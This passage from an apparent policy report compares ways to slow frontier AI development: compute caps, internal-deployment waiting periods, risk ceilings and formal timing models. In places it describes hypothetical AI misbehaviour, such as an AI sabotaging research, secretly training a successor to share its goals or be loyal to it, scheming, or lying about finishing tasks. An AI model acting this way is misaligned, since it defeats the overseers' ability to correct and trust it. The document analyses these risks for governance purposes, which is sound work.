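To make time for slow alignment experiments, a company or government has to slow the research that makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean note that it can do this only by cutting an input, such as chips or labour, or by requiring safeguards that make the inputs less productive, such as a ban on neuralese. The proposed measures would delay dangerous AI by very different amounts. A six-week delay to one training run might postpone it by two or three days, while a cap on research computing power might postpone it by about a year.

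### From fewer chips to a later date

Nearly all the published estimates of delay come from the AI Futures Project's model. In the model, AI improves as companies train it with more computing power and more efficient algorithms. Better algorithms come from research, which needs chips for experiments, and each gain takes more research than the last.

The group estimates that a tenfold cut in research chips would make an intelligence explosion take six times as long, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. The slowdown is less than tenfold because the company keeps its best model and continues to improve it. The company also takes longer to reach each new level of capability, so it has found more algorithmic improvements by then, which make up for some of the missing chips.

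Suppose that the number of chips falls by a factor k, that research effort falls by a factor r as a result, and that each doubling of efficiency makes the next percentage gain take 2^β times as much research. The slowdown is then roughly

slowdown = r^(1/(1+β)) × k^(β/(1+β))

If ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0), the slowdown equals the fall in research effort. If they get harder very quickly, algorithms barely improve and the slowdown approaches the full factor k. For instance, if a tenfold cut in chips reduced research effort fourfold and β were 1, progress would take √40 (about 6.3) times as long.

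### A full stop

The simplest measure is to forbid any improvement to the most capable models. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could do this today with almost no preparation by letting companies use their chips only to serve customers.

A stop that covers research as well as training delays later models by about as long as it lasts. If it covers only large training runs, the delay is much shorter, because researchers keep finding better algorithms to use when training resumes. This difference is easy to miss in a company's announcement. In the pause that Irving describes, the company could stop only its frontier training runs, or it could also stop small capability experiments.

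A company could evade a full stop by training on chips that the auditors don't know about. It could also disguise research as customer business, for instance by having an outside firm do AI research with its models and then using the results itself.

### Minimum shares and a cap

The AI Futures Project's second option lets development continue on a small share of the chips. In its August example, a company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Outside auditors with extensive access to the company would check these percentages.

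The publication rule means the auditors don't have to decide which experiments are really about safety. If a company used the safety share for capability research, it would pay for the work and its competitors would get the results for free. But a company might also avoid using its best algorithms in safety experiments, since publishing the code would reveal them, and this would make the experiments less relevant to its real models. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise the share to 25% only if the arrangement produced mostly safety progress. Even then, the group assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would.

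A minimum for safety research doesn't delay capabilities by itself. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to show that capabilities arrive later only if the chips for safety come from capability research. If a company takes them from its customers instead, capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. In the August example, the 70% minimum for customers ensures that the chips come from capability research.

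Larsen and Dean's cap limits capability research directly. In their illustration, a company cuts capability research from about two thirds of its computing power to 20%. The share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the shares for misuse monitoring and for other research, including safety, each rise from 4% to 11%.

Under the stricter 15% cap, a company that had used 64% for capability research would have to cut that share by a factor of 4.3. If a tenfold cut makes progress six times slower, a 4.3-fold cut should make it about three times slower. An intelligence explosion that would otherwise come six months after the cap began would then come after about 18 months, a delay of one year. This rough check ignores the chips that companies would keep buying, but it agrees with Larsen and Dean's estimate of about a year for a cap that starts in January 2027.

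Because the cap is a percentage, the computing power it allows for research would grow as a company bought more chips. Under the AI Futures model's assumption that computing power grows by about 180% a year, 15% of a company's chips would provide as much computing power after about 17 months as the 64% it uses today. The company would still do less research than it would without the cap, but regulators who wanted to hold research at a fixed level would have to keep lowering the percentage.

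Companies could also get around a limit by relabeling capability work as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that a rule counting everything a company does as capability work would prevent this, but would also stop the company from moving chips to safety research or customers. They propose a narrower definition that counts doubtful cases as capability work and ignores projects that use very little computing power.

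### How much research depends on chips

A cap on computing power works well only if researchers can't make much progress without large experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is sceptical that such limits are enough on their own. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power developing each one took. For the innovations that used significant resources, the computing power needed doubled every year. This growth would make a cap more effective over time, but a cap can't do much about good ideas that need little computing power to test.

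More recent evidence favours the cap. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the company's faster progress to AI, compared with METR's 80%. The lower estimate allows for the fact that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more chips for testing their ideas.

Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in algorithms is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Under this formula, cutting research chips by a factor of 4.3 slows that progress by a factor of only about 1.9 if labour stays the same. The six months in the earlier example would become less than a year instead of 18 months. But the AIs doing the research also run on chips, so a cap would probably reduce labour as well. If both inputs fell by a factor of 4.3, so would the rate of progress.

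Limits on chips would also slow AI if there is no intelligence explosion. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model that rules out an explosion driven by software alone. It finds that if computing power grew half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would also grow half as fast. If that length now doubles every seven months, it would then double every fourteen.

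### A waiting period

A waiting period leaves the chips alone but keeps each new model out of the research for a set time.

Suppose a company's current AI doubles the speed of research, its new model would quadruple it, and the following model needs 12 months of research at ordinary speed. Without a wait, the new model gets this done in three months. With a two-month wait, the company spends two months working at double speed, which completes four months' worth, and then needs two more months at quadruple speed for the other eight. The job takes four months instead of three, so the two-month wait has cost one month. In general,

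delay per model = waiting period × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed)

If the new model speeds up research by only 10%, a 60-day wait costs about five days.

The formula holds as long as each model finishes its wait before the next one is ready. Once research is faster than that, the company falls further and further behind the models it could be using. A 60-day-old model is two months out of date at ordinary speed, but if research is ten times faster, it is behind by what would ordinarily be 20 months of progress. The rule, which Amodei calls a "control rod" for the automation loop, therefore has little effect at first and a much larger one during an intelligence explosion.

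Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimates for a 60-to-90-day wait, under the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Gould and Bostock used the group's latest model to estimate how much later superintelligence would arrive. The figures for the first two milestones are medians:

| Length of wait | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-expert-dominating AI | Superintelligence |
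|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later (60-day wait) |

Each day of waiting delays the arrival of top-expert-dominating AI by a little under two days. Even a 90-day wait would fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The AI Futures Project has suggested a nine-month wait. At the same ratio, that would add about 15 months, but the ratio is a rule of thumb and may not hold for a wait that long.

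annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how such a rule might operate. The company would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version of the model, and the clock would start from there. Until it ran out, the company could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for example to fight a harmful model that was already causing damage.

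Under this rule, the company could keep training the model during the wait. annawang considered forbidding that too, but thought companies would then submit fewer versions for testing and unused improvements in algorithms would pile up.

Most obviously, companies could get around the rule by claiming that a new model isn't much better than the last one, so annawang would penalise those that misjudged the improvement. A company could also use a rival's newest public model for its research. And auditors would have to tell AI research from other work, since customers could still use the new model for everything else.

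According to the AI Futures Project, another benefit is that during the wait the newest AI has no chance to sabotage research or secretly train its successor to share its goals. The public might also get to use a model before it starts building other models, which would give outsiders more time to find problems.

### Anthropic's two delays

In November 2026, alongside its 14-day wait, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data.

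According to Lifland, the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The 14-day wait is shorter, but it would postpone them about ten times as long if Anthropic kept it up until top-expert-dominating AI.

Part of the reason is that the wait applies to every new frontier model, while the pretraining delay happens once. The rest is that Anthropic's staff and existing AIs could keep running experiments during the six weeks, and the postponed model will benefit from what they find. The company loses only the extra help the new model would have given its researchers in that time. If that model would have made research 7% faster, the loss is slightly under three days by the formula above.

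Lifland calls such a store of unused improvements a "software overhang". It risks a sudden jump once training resumes, and China could steal the improvements in the meantime. Slowing the research is a much more effective way to delay AI than postponing the training run. The six weeks could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses them to improve its security.

The 14-day wait looks better by comparison, but it is still very short. Häggström's figure of 84 days is generous because it assumes that each wait adds its full length. Gould and Bostock's figure is 37 days. Lifland nevertheless calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and thinks they are good practice for a longer wait.

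All these figures also assume that the restricted company's progress determines when superintelligence first arrives. If Anthropic's rivals are only a few months behind and don't wait, restricting Anthropic may hardly delay it.

### A limit on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project's fourth option limits the risk of catastrophe directly, whereas the measures so far slow AI whether or not it is dangerous at the time. Several independent assessors with employee-like access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and could, for example, forbid any company to run more than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe in a month.

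This is a very high limit by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group chose 1% because it doubts that the United States could do much better alone while staying ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴), close to the 40% that the group hopes for under careful American regulation.

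If the slowdown worked, the monthly limit would have to fall. The same monthly risk would add up to about 60% over 30 months, and keeping the total at 40% would require a limit of just under 0.6% a month. But the group expects the early months to be safer than the later ones, so real companies might not reach the limit every month.

Nobody can predict how much delay such a rule would cause, because a company could continue at full speed if it persuaded the assessors that its AI was safe, and would otherwise have to stop. The outcome would depend on the assessors, and companies would put pressure on them. Even honest assessors would struggle, because they might conclude that an AI is probably not scheming without being able to show that the monthly risk is below 1%.

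### Limits on inputs or proof of safety

In August the AI Futures Project called a well-run limit on risk its best guess at the ideal system. Under a risk limit, a company could earn permission to continue by keeping its AI's reasoning readable, even if this made the AI less efficient. A cap on computing power gives a company no reason to choose safer designs. If testers caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, a cap wouldn't require the company to withdraw the model, which would be the right response. Much of the delay from a cap also comes early, while the AIs are still weak, and the group would rather have it late in the intelligence explosion.

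By late November the group was arguing for caps. It published a post called *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Lifland described this as a disagreement with Amodei, who wants to block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have kept up.

The two positions are more compatible than they seem. Even in August the group warned that a risk limit would take longer to prepare and could fail badly if the people running it were incompetent or malicious. Auditors can count chips, but assessors have to judge risk, and nobody can prove that their judgement was biased. A risk limit might also encourage companies to make their current models safe while neglecting research that would take years to produce results.

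The two approaches also overlap in practice. Lifland points out that a rule requiring safeguards needs a consequence for companies that lack them, which is usually that they have to stop training. Someone then has to check that they have stopped, so both approaches need audited disclosure of how companies use their computing power.

If the United States acts alone, it can delay AI development by perhaps a year. Setting up a system of trusted assessors could take much of that time, so a cap makes more sense. An international agreement that lasted for many years would leave time to build something better.

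### Which limit works best if the forecasts are wrong

These estimates are much less certain than they look. Lifland describes the delays from a waiting period as medians of very wide ranges, and Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of their proposal. Gould and Bostock's results agree with Lifland's, but this is weak confirmation because Gould and Bostock used a model from Lifland's group.

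Small changes to the model can shift the forecast more than the policies do. ronbodkin changed only how AIs acquire research taste, and the forecast date for top-expert-dominating AI moved 20 months later. No one has observed a company under any of these restrictions for long enough to say which version of the model is more accurate.

The ranking of the measures also depends on how fast AI would otherwise advance. A cap multiplies the time remaining, so it adds the least delay in the fast scenarios a government would fear most. A threefold slowdown adds four months if the explosion is two months away and four years if it is two years away. A waiting period, by contrast, has the greatest effect when research is fastest.

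In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and a colleague, writing as elifland and romeo, judge caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking companies from using new models internally, mostly as part of a system of risk assessment. Leaving politics aside, elifland and romeo would combine caps and waiting periods, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later. If only one is possible, they would push for whichever is easier to get.

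## When to slow and for how long: what formal models say

A few economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of when to slow AI development, and whether to slow it at all. Their results depend mostly on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured.

### Risk per month and risk per step

State risk is the danger of having an AI of a given capability in the world, and each month the AI runs gives it another chance to act against its developers. Step risk is the danger of building a stronger AI whose properties nobody yet knows. This risk depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes. Gan takes the distinction from a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom.

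Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. Suppose AI reaches top-expert level in four steps, each with a 5% risk, and every month carries a 1% state risk. Over 10 months the risks add up to 10 + 20 = 30%, and over 20 months to 20 + 20 = 40%. (These are hazards, and a total of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), or 26% and 33% here.) The slower path is safer only if the extra time lets safety research cut the total risk by more than a quarter. If research halved both kinds of risk, the total would fall to 20%, a probability of 18%.

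A pause stops step risk (the risk from moving to more capable AI), but state risk (the ongoing risk from the AI people already have) continues. Because state risk is higher when existing AI is more capable, pausing is safest while AI is weak.

Gan proves that if safety research achieves nothing, a constant cap on the share of computing power used for capability research raises total risk. In Gan's main scenario, a cap of 7.7% raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that makes researchers use 21-month-old models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of its delay comes late, when AI is most dangerous.

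One exception is that a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything, because chips keep accumulating and the company later passes through the dangerous stage more quickly. Critics of pauses fear this same catching up, but it helps in the model because Gan assumes that a step is no riskier when taken quickly. If rushing makes steps riskier, the benefit could disappear.

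### Bostrom's model of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive if the only aim is to give people alive today as many good years as possible. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The patient could wait for a better surgeon, but might die in the meantime.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching now would give people longer lives on average as long as the risk of extinction was below 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they have left without it.

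If people can also wait, their expected remaining years are

years = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

Here t is the launch date, m₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The risk of extinction from launching today is p₀, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The first term is the number of years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

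The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, that threshold is about 19%. If research cuts it by 50% a year, waiting achieves more and the threshold drops to 3.4%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these best waits:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
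| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense only when the initial risk is high and research makes slow but real progress. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify a long delay, and if progress is very fast, a short wait is enough.

### Moving fast, then pausing

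A second version of the model supports a late pause. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once human-level AI exists, because researchers can study the real system and get its help. In one example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. If such an AI existed today, the best pause before deploying it would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%.

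These pauses end exactly when Bostrom assumes that progress slows. Their length therefore comes from a guess about when the easy gains will run out, and the model provides little evidence for any particular length.

If people can also choose how fast to reach human-level AI, it is often best to hurry. Suppose human-level AI is five years away by default and the starting risk is 20%. The best course is then to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which still launches it 3.7 years sooner. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the starting risk is 80%, the best course is to take the full five years and then pause for another 2.2.

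Other assumptions can reverse the advice:

- Caring less about the distant future lengthens the wait. In the simple model, a 3% yearly discount on future years of life changes the answer from launching at once to waiting 29 years, for a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year.
- If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the answer in that case goes back to launching at once.
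- Better medicine makes waiting cheaper. If death rates fell to the post-launch level before the launch, the 1.3-year pause at 50% risk would become 6.3 years, or about 15 years with a discount of 1.5%.
- A more dangerous world makes waiting more costly. If weaker AI caused wars or epidemics that doubled the death rate, the pause at 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months.

The best launch date also differs between people, because someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose and less time to wait for a safer launch.

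Bostrom doesn't conclude that governments should impose such a pause. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to pause and use up its own lead, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. A strictly enforced international ban might never end, since development could not continue anywhere.

### Whose lives count

The model counts only people now alive, and its results change greatly if the aim is instead for humanity to survive. Suppose dangers other than AI had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year (an invented figure). The loss from a year's delay would then be 0.1% instead of about 2.5%. If research cut the risk from AI by 10% a year, the risk threshold for launching would fall from 19% to 0.9%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait would be 29 years instead of eight months.

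Bostrom leaves this wider question for later work. His earlier research showed that very long delays can be right if future generations count.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström blames him for publishing the narrow analysis first, even though politicians may take it literally. Häggström also objects that people care about more than their own years of life. He suspects most people would be appalled if asked what risk of extinction they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. The paper doesn't discuss consent.

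Other critics point out that the calculation treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Most people would find the second launch monstrous. The model also leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI.

Bostrom replied to such criticism that he doesn't endorse this ethical view as a whole and that it may be one part of a better one. This is a reasonable defence of working out the mathematics. But it also means readers can't treat the waits in the table as advice without first deciding how much future people, consent and fairness matter.

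### A risk ceiling and a deadline

Gan models the period from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. In the model, a regulator promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so that a rival can't overtake.

A company divides its growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Three equations describe what follows:

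growth of capability = φ(F) × √(xK)

growth of safety knowledge = a × 0.086 × y(s) per month

monthly hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × growth of capability] × e^(−S)

F is capability, which goes from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert level. K is the company's computing power, which doubles every six months, and x and s are the shares of it used for capability and safety research. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1 because better AIs speed up research.

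S is the stock of safety knowledge. In the hazard equation, h is state risk and k is step risk, and knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. The productivity of safety research is a, and Gan's central value for it is 1. The function y(s) gives the relative amount of learning when a share s of the chips goes to safety. It equals 1 at the usual share of 5% and 2.74 when all the chips go to safety, so twenty times the chips produce less than three times the learning. At the central value of a and the usual share, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later risk.

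At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Three quarters of that risk falls in the last three months, when AI advances through the upper half of its capability range.

The ceiling is 4.9% a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final AI would be 57 times the ceiling. Whether the company can get under it in time is a matter of arithmetic:

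1. Since 57 is about 2 multiplied by itself 5.8 times, research has to halve the risk 5.8 times.
2. With every chip on safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months.
3. The whole job takes about 17 months (5.8 × 2.9).
4. The company has 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows.

The two promises therefore look compatible at the central value for safety research productivity. But if productivity were half that, the research would take 34 months and no policy could keep both promises. The break-even point is 57% of the central value, which is optimistic because it assumes that all chips are used for safety research the whole time and none are left to develop the AI.

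### Learning first, then replaying development

Gan's main policy deals with this by stopping development at the Automated Coder and putting all computing power into safety research for a year. In that year the company's computing power quadruples. The company can then use an eighth of its chips, instead of half, to follow its original 18-month path with every milestone exactly a year late, and keep the other seven eighths on safety.

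This policy meets both commitments if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the central value. Between 57% and 69%, nobody knows whether another policy would meet them. Under this policy, the chance of catastrophe is 8% at 69% and 2% at the central value, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario.

In exchange for this safety, customers get no AI services for 30 months and, over the first five years, lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received. The five-year loss is fairly small only because AI is much better and more plentiful in the later years.

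If the regulator could be sure that research productivity was at least at the central value, a version with smaller losses for customers would be enough. The company would spend 7.5 months on learning alone, and customers would lose about half the value of the first two years but only 4.1% of the value over five years. At the central value, this version leaves an 8% risk.

The weakest assumption here may be that computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever the company does. A company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for those chips, so the policy would probably need public money. If computing power didn't grow, the replay would also take half of the company's chips instead of an eighth.

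### When a pause is worth most

Learning first means stopping at the Automated Coder, which is earlier than many people who argue for a late pause would like. Gan measures what another month of pause is worth at any point:

value of a month = (safety knowledge gained × hazard still ahead) − state risk of the present AI

At the start, the hazard still ahead is 1.386, equivalent to a 75% probability. With the usual safety share, a month of pause is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. This value falls as development continues, because the present AI gets more dangerous and new knowledge has less remaining risk to reduce, and after month 15.9 further pausing does harm.

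This calculation assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout, whereas people who favour a late pause expect it to become more productive. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which the chips for capability research move to safety, after which the company repeats its original path:

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Fall in risk from pausing at once | Fall in risk from the best date |
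|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

A threefold rise in productivity doesn't by itself change the best date to slow down, because much of the rise comes in the last few months, when the AI is already dangerous and little time remains to use what researchers learn. Waiting reduces the risk only if lessons from weaker AIs also lose much of their value. Even then, the risk falls only from 30% to 27%.

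The case for waiting is stronger if development is slower. When Gan stretches the full-speed period to 36 months, the best date in the last row moves to month 26, and waiting gains about 6 points instead of 3. Someone who expects safety research to become ten times as productive would probably want to wait even longer, but Gan doesn't test that.

Bostrom is more favourable to late pauses partly because he assumes that safety progress jumps when human-level AI arrives. In the main version of his model, he also assumes that an AI waiting for deployment adds no danger of its own, whereas Gan counts its state risk every month. Neither model includes the chance that an agreement to pause breaks down.

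A ceiling on monthly risk limits when a pause can start. Under the assumptions in the table's last row, no 12-month pause of this kind meets the 4.9% ceiling. With a ceiling of 15% a month, the pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, too much of the knowledge goes out of date, and if it starts later, the company has already broken the ceiling.

### What a year of delay buys

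How a company uses its chips during a slowdown matters more in Gan's model than the length of the delay. The table compares six rules. All but the last use up the full year of delay, and a minus sign means that the rule makes catastrophe more likely:

| Rule | Fall in risk at central productivity | Fall in risk at a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 58.6 points | 15.3 points |
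| Pause, with research chips moved to safety | 54.8 points | 20.8 points |
| Pause, with all chips serving customers | 12.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 10.5 points | −24.5 points |
| Newest models kept out of capability research | 6.8 points | −12.1 points |
| Chips moved from customers to safety, with no delay | 29.1 points | 7.4 points |

With productivity at its central value, a pause that moves research chips to safety cuts the risk more than four times as much as a pause that gives all the chips to customers. Moving chips from customers to safety without a delay also cuts the risk more than the pause that gives them all to customers. The AI Futures Project's stopgap pause gives them all to customers.

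The ceiling and the restriction on new models do badly because most of their delay comes late, when every extra month is dangerous. They do much better in versions where AI stays dangerous after it reaches top-expert level. In one, the ceiling cuts the risk by 52 points and the restriction by 30, because the extra knowledge keeps protecting people afterwards. That version may be closer to reality, because superintelligence would still lie ahead.

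A fixed rule about chips sets the delay in advance but leaves the risk uncertain. A ceiling sets the risk in advance, so the delay depends on how productive the research is. If the ceiling stays at 4.9% and research is half as productive as expected, the delay grows from 12 months to 25. At a quarter of the expected productivity, it grows to 52 months, far longer than the lead over a rival would allow.

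### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A regulator could adjust the speed of development as people learn, instead of choosing one speed in advance. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that gains more from a technology than society does, or suffers less from its harms. The company can learn about the dangers "by doing" (scaling the technology up) or "by waiting" (studying it at its present scale). In the model, scaling up is irreversible, while waiting delays the benefits.

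They prove that no policy gives the regulator a better worst-case outcome than an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may advance by each date. The regulator raises the cap faster or slower as evidence comes in. The guarantee holds whatever the company privately knows, and however much more willing it is than society to take risks.

The reasoning is that a company inclined to go faster than society wants has no selfish reason to be too careful. If it stays below the limit, it has probably learned something worrying or wants to keep the option of stopping, and society benefits from that caution too. The regulator therefore only needs to restrain companies that want to go too fast, not tax or reward the rest.

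Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the regulator would in some cases later want to depart from any other policy with this guarantee. Both results still hold if safety research can make a dangerous technology safe over time, provided this gets no easier as the technology grows.

This favours a limit that responds to evidence over a pause until a fixed date. But to set the limit, the regulator has to estimate how dangerous the technology is and how fast safety research will make it safer. Two regulators who disagreed on these estimates could follow the same theorem and set very different limits.

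Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by adding safety tests to his model. The riskier the AI is, the more likely it is to fail each test, and people decide after each result whether to launch. In one example, the tests lengthen the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cut the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly increase the risk. People do better with tests in both cases, but only if they are willing to act on the results.

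### The guesses behind the numbers

Gan's main scenario rests on judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. These include the 18 months, the 75% risk at full speed, the 40% risk under careful regulation, the three leading companies and the year available for delay. Other inputs, such as how a company divides its chips, are illustrative.

Even the central estimate of how productive safety research is comes from these judgements. Gan treats the fall from 75% to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates from this that a month of research must remove 8.3% of later risk. Because the model assumes that a year's pause would help a lot, it can't be evidence for that claim. It can only show what else would follow if the assumption were true.

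Some of the conclusions hold up when the inputs change:

- The risk at full speed could be much lower. At 25%, 10% or 5%, the productivity thresholds of 57% and 69% don't move, as long as the regulator tightens the ceiling in proportion.
- Development could be slower. If the full-speed period lasted 36 months, the thresholds would fall to 50% and 59%. Learning first would still be best if early knowledge kept its value, but customers would lose 43% of five-year value instead of 13%.
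- Some results follow from the algebra whatever the numbers are. A tight ceiling requires a minimum amount of safety knowledge before the deadline. If research might be arbitrarily unproductive, nobody can guarantee both promises.

The success of learning first is more fragile. If half of what researchers learn from early AIs no longer applies to the final ones, the policy works only if research is at least 7% more productive than the central value, so it fails in Gan's own scenario. The 8% risk also covers only the period up to top-expert level. In the main version, the danger ends there, perhaps because AIs that are still under control can help to align their successors, but many people who want a slowdown at human level expect the worst danger to come later.

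A regulator would need to know how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, and how much of the resulting knowledge still applies to stronger AIs. The 2026 experiments in which AIs reduced known alignment failures provide some early evidence on the second question, since some of the methods also worked on larger models. They help much less with the first, because nobody knows how much a better test score reduces the chance of catastrophe.

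## Whether the extra time would go to safety work

In Gan's model, a pause reduces the risk of catastrophe far more if the company moves its research chips to safety work than if it uses them to serve customers. But the company earns money by serving customers. Michael Dickens, who wants a halt before AI reaches human level, asked in 2025 why a company with human-level AI would use it for alignment research when the same AI could make products or build a stronger model.

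### Why a company might choose alignment

Companies have a commercial reason to do some alignment work. Few customers want an agent that breaks into other companies' computers or lies about having finished a task, so companies try to fix the failures that customers notice. They have a much weaker commercial reason to address what most supporters of a slowdown fear, which is that a model that behaves well now might turn against people once it is far more capable.

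Another reply to Dickens is that safety work may need less computing power than capability research, so a company could do a lot of it without giving up much. The experiment in which nine copies of Claude looked for ways to supervise a stronger model cost about $18,000, so a billion dollars would pay for more than 50,000 like it. But some safety work is more expensive, such as watching an AI work on its own for days. The AI researchers also run on chips, and the company could sell that chip time instead of using it for alignment. If progress depends on how fast people can check the results, the company also has to give up its best human researchers' time.

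The leaders may also fear misaligned AI as much as anyone does, but an executive who shares that fear can still race, reasoning that a rival would cause the catastrophe anyway. A slowdown that binds every company weakens this excuse, since nobody can use the time to build a stronger model. Companies would still compete for customers, so product work would probably be the main competing use for the chips and staff that alignment research needs.

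In Larsen and Dean's illustration of a cap, most of the computing power taken from capability research goes to products. Research that doesn't advance capabilities nearly triples, but a cap alone doesn't require a company to make that increase.

### Who manages the pause

Who runs a pause may matter more than how long it lasts. One person who argues this would prefer a one-year pause run by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research to a three-year pause run by the average head of an AI company, at least if a government orders the pause and it comes late.

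The reasoning is that AIs would do most of the research, so its speed would depend on how capable the AIs people could trust were and how quickly people could understand their findings. A good manager would use the most capable AIs that weren't yet misaligned, monitor them closely, and allow more capable ones as the research made them safer. The manager would also have to keep rivals from stealing any improvements, because a rival who caught up could force the pause to end.

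The argument comes with some invented numbers for how AIs might speed up research and how dangerous they might be. The last two columns follow from them:

| AI in use | Speed-up of research | Yearly risk of existential catastrophe | Time to do 40 years of research | Total risk over that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 10-fold | 0.2% | 4 years | 0.8% |
| Middle | 20-fold | 1% | 2 years | 2% |
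| Strongest | 40-fold | 5% | 1 year | 5% |

With these numbers, time still matters a good deal, because a manager with four years can get the same research done at about a sixth of the risk a manager with one year has to take. But a manager might also find ways to make the weaker AIs faster without making them more dangerous, for example with training data made for alignment research. The argument's proponent guesses that good management could speed up safety research more than tenfold compared with bad management, while making a pause ten times as long would take an immense political effort.

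Nobody has measured that tenfold difference. Heads of AI companies might also manage safety research better than the argument assumes, since they have experience with capabilities research. One critic expects everyone to die as soon as any pause of fixed length ends, however well people manage it. On that view, the only benefit of a pause is the extra years of life it provides, so a three-year pause is three times as good as a one-year pause.

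A government that orders a pause could at least set conditions on who directs the research. If a company pauses voluntarily, its existing leaders stay in charge, and their past conduct is the best guide to what they would do.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the problem of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI publicly promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

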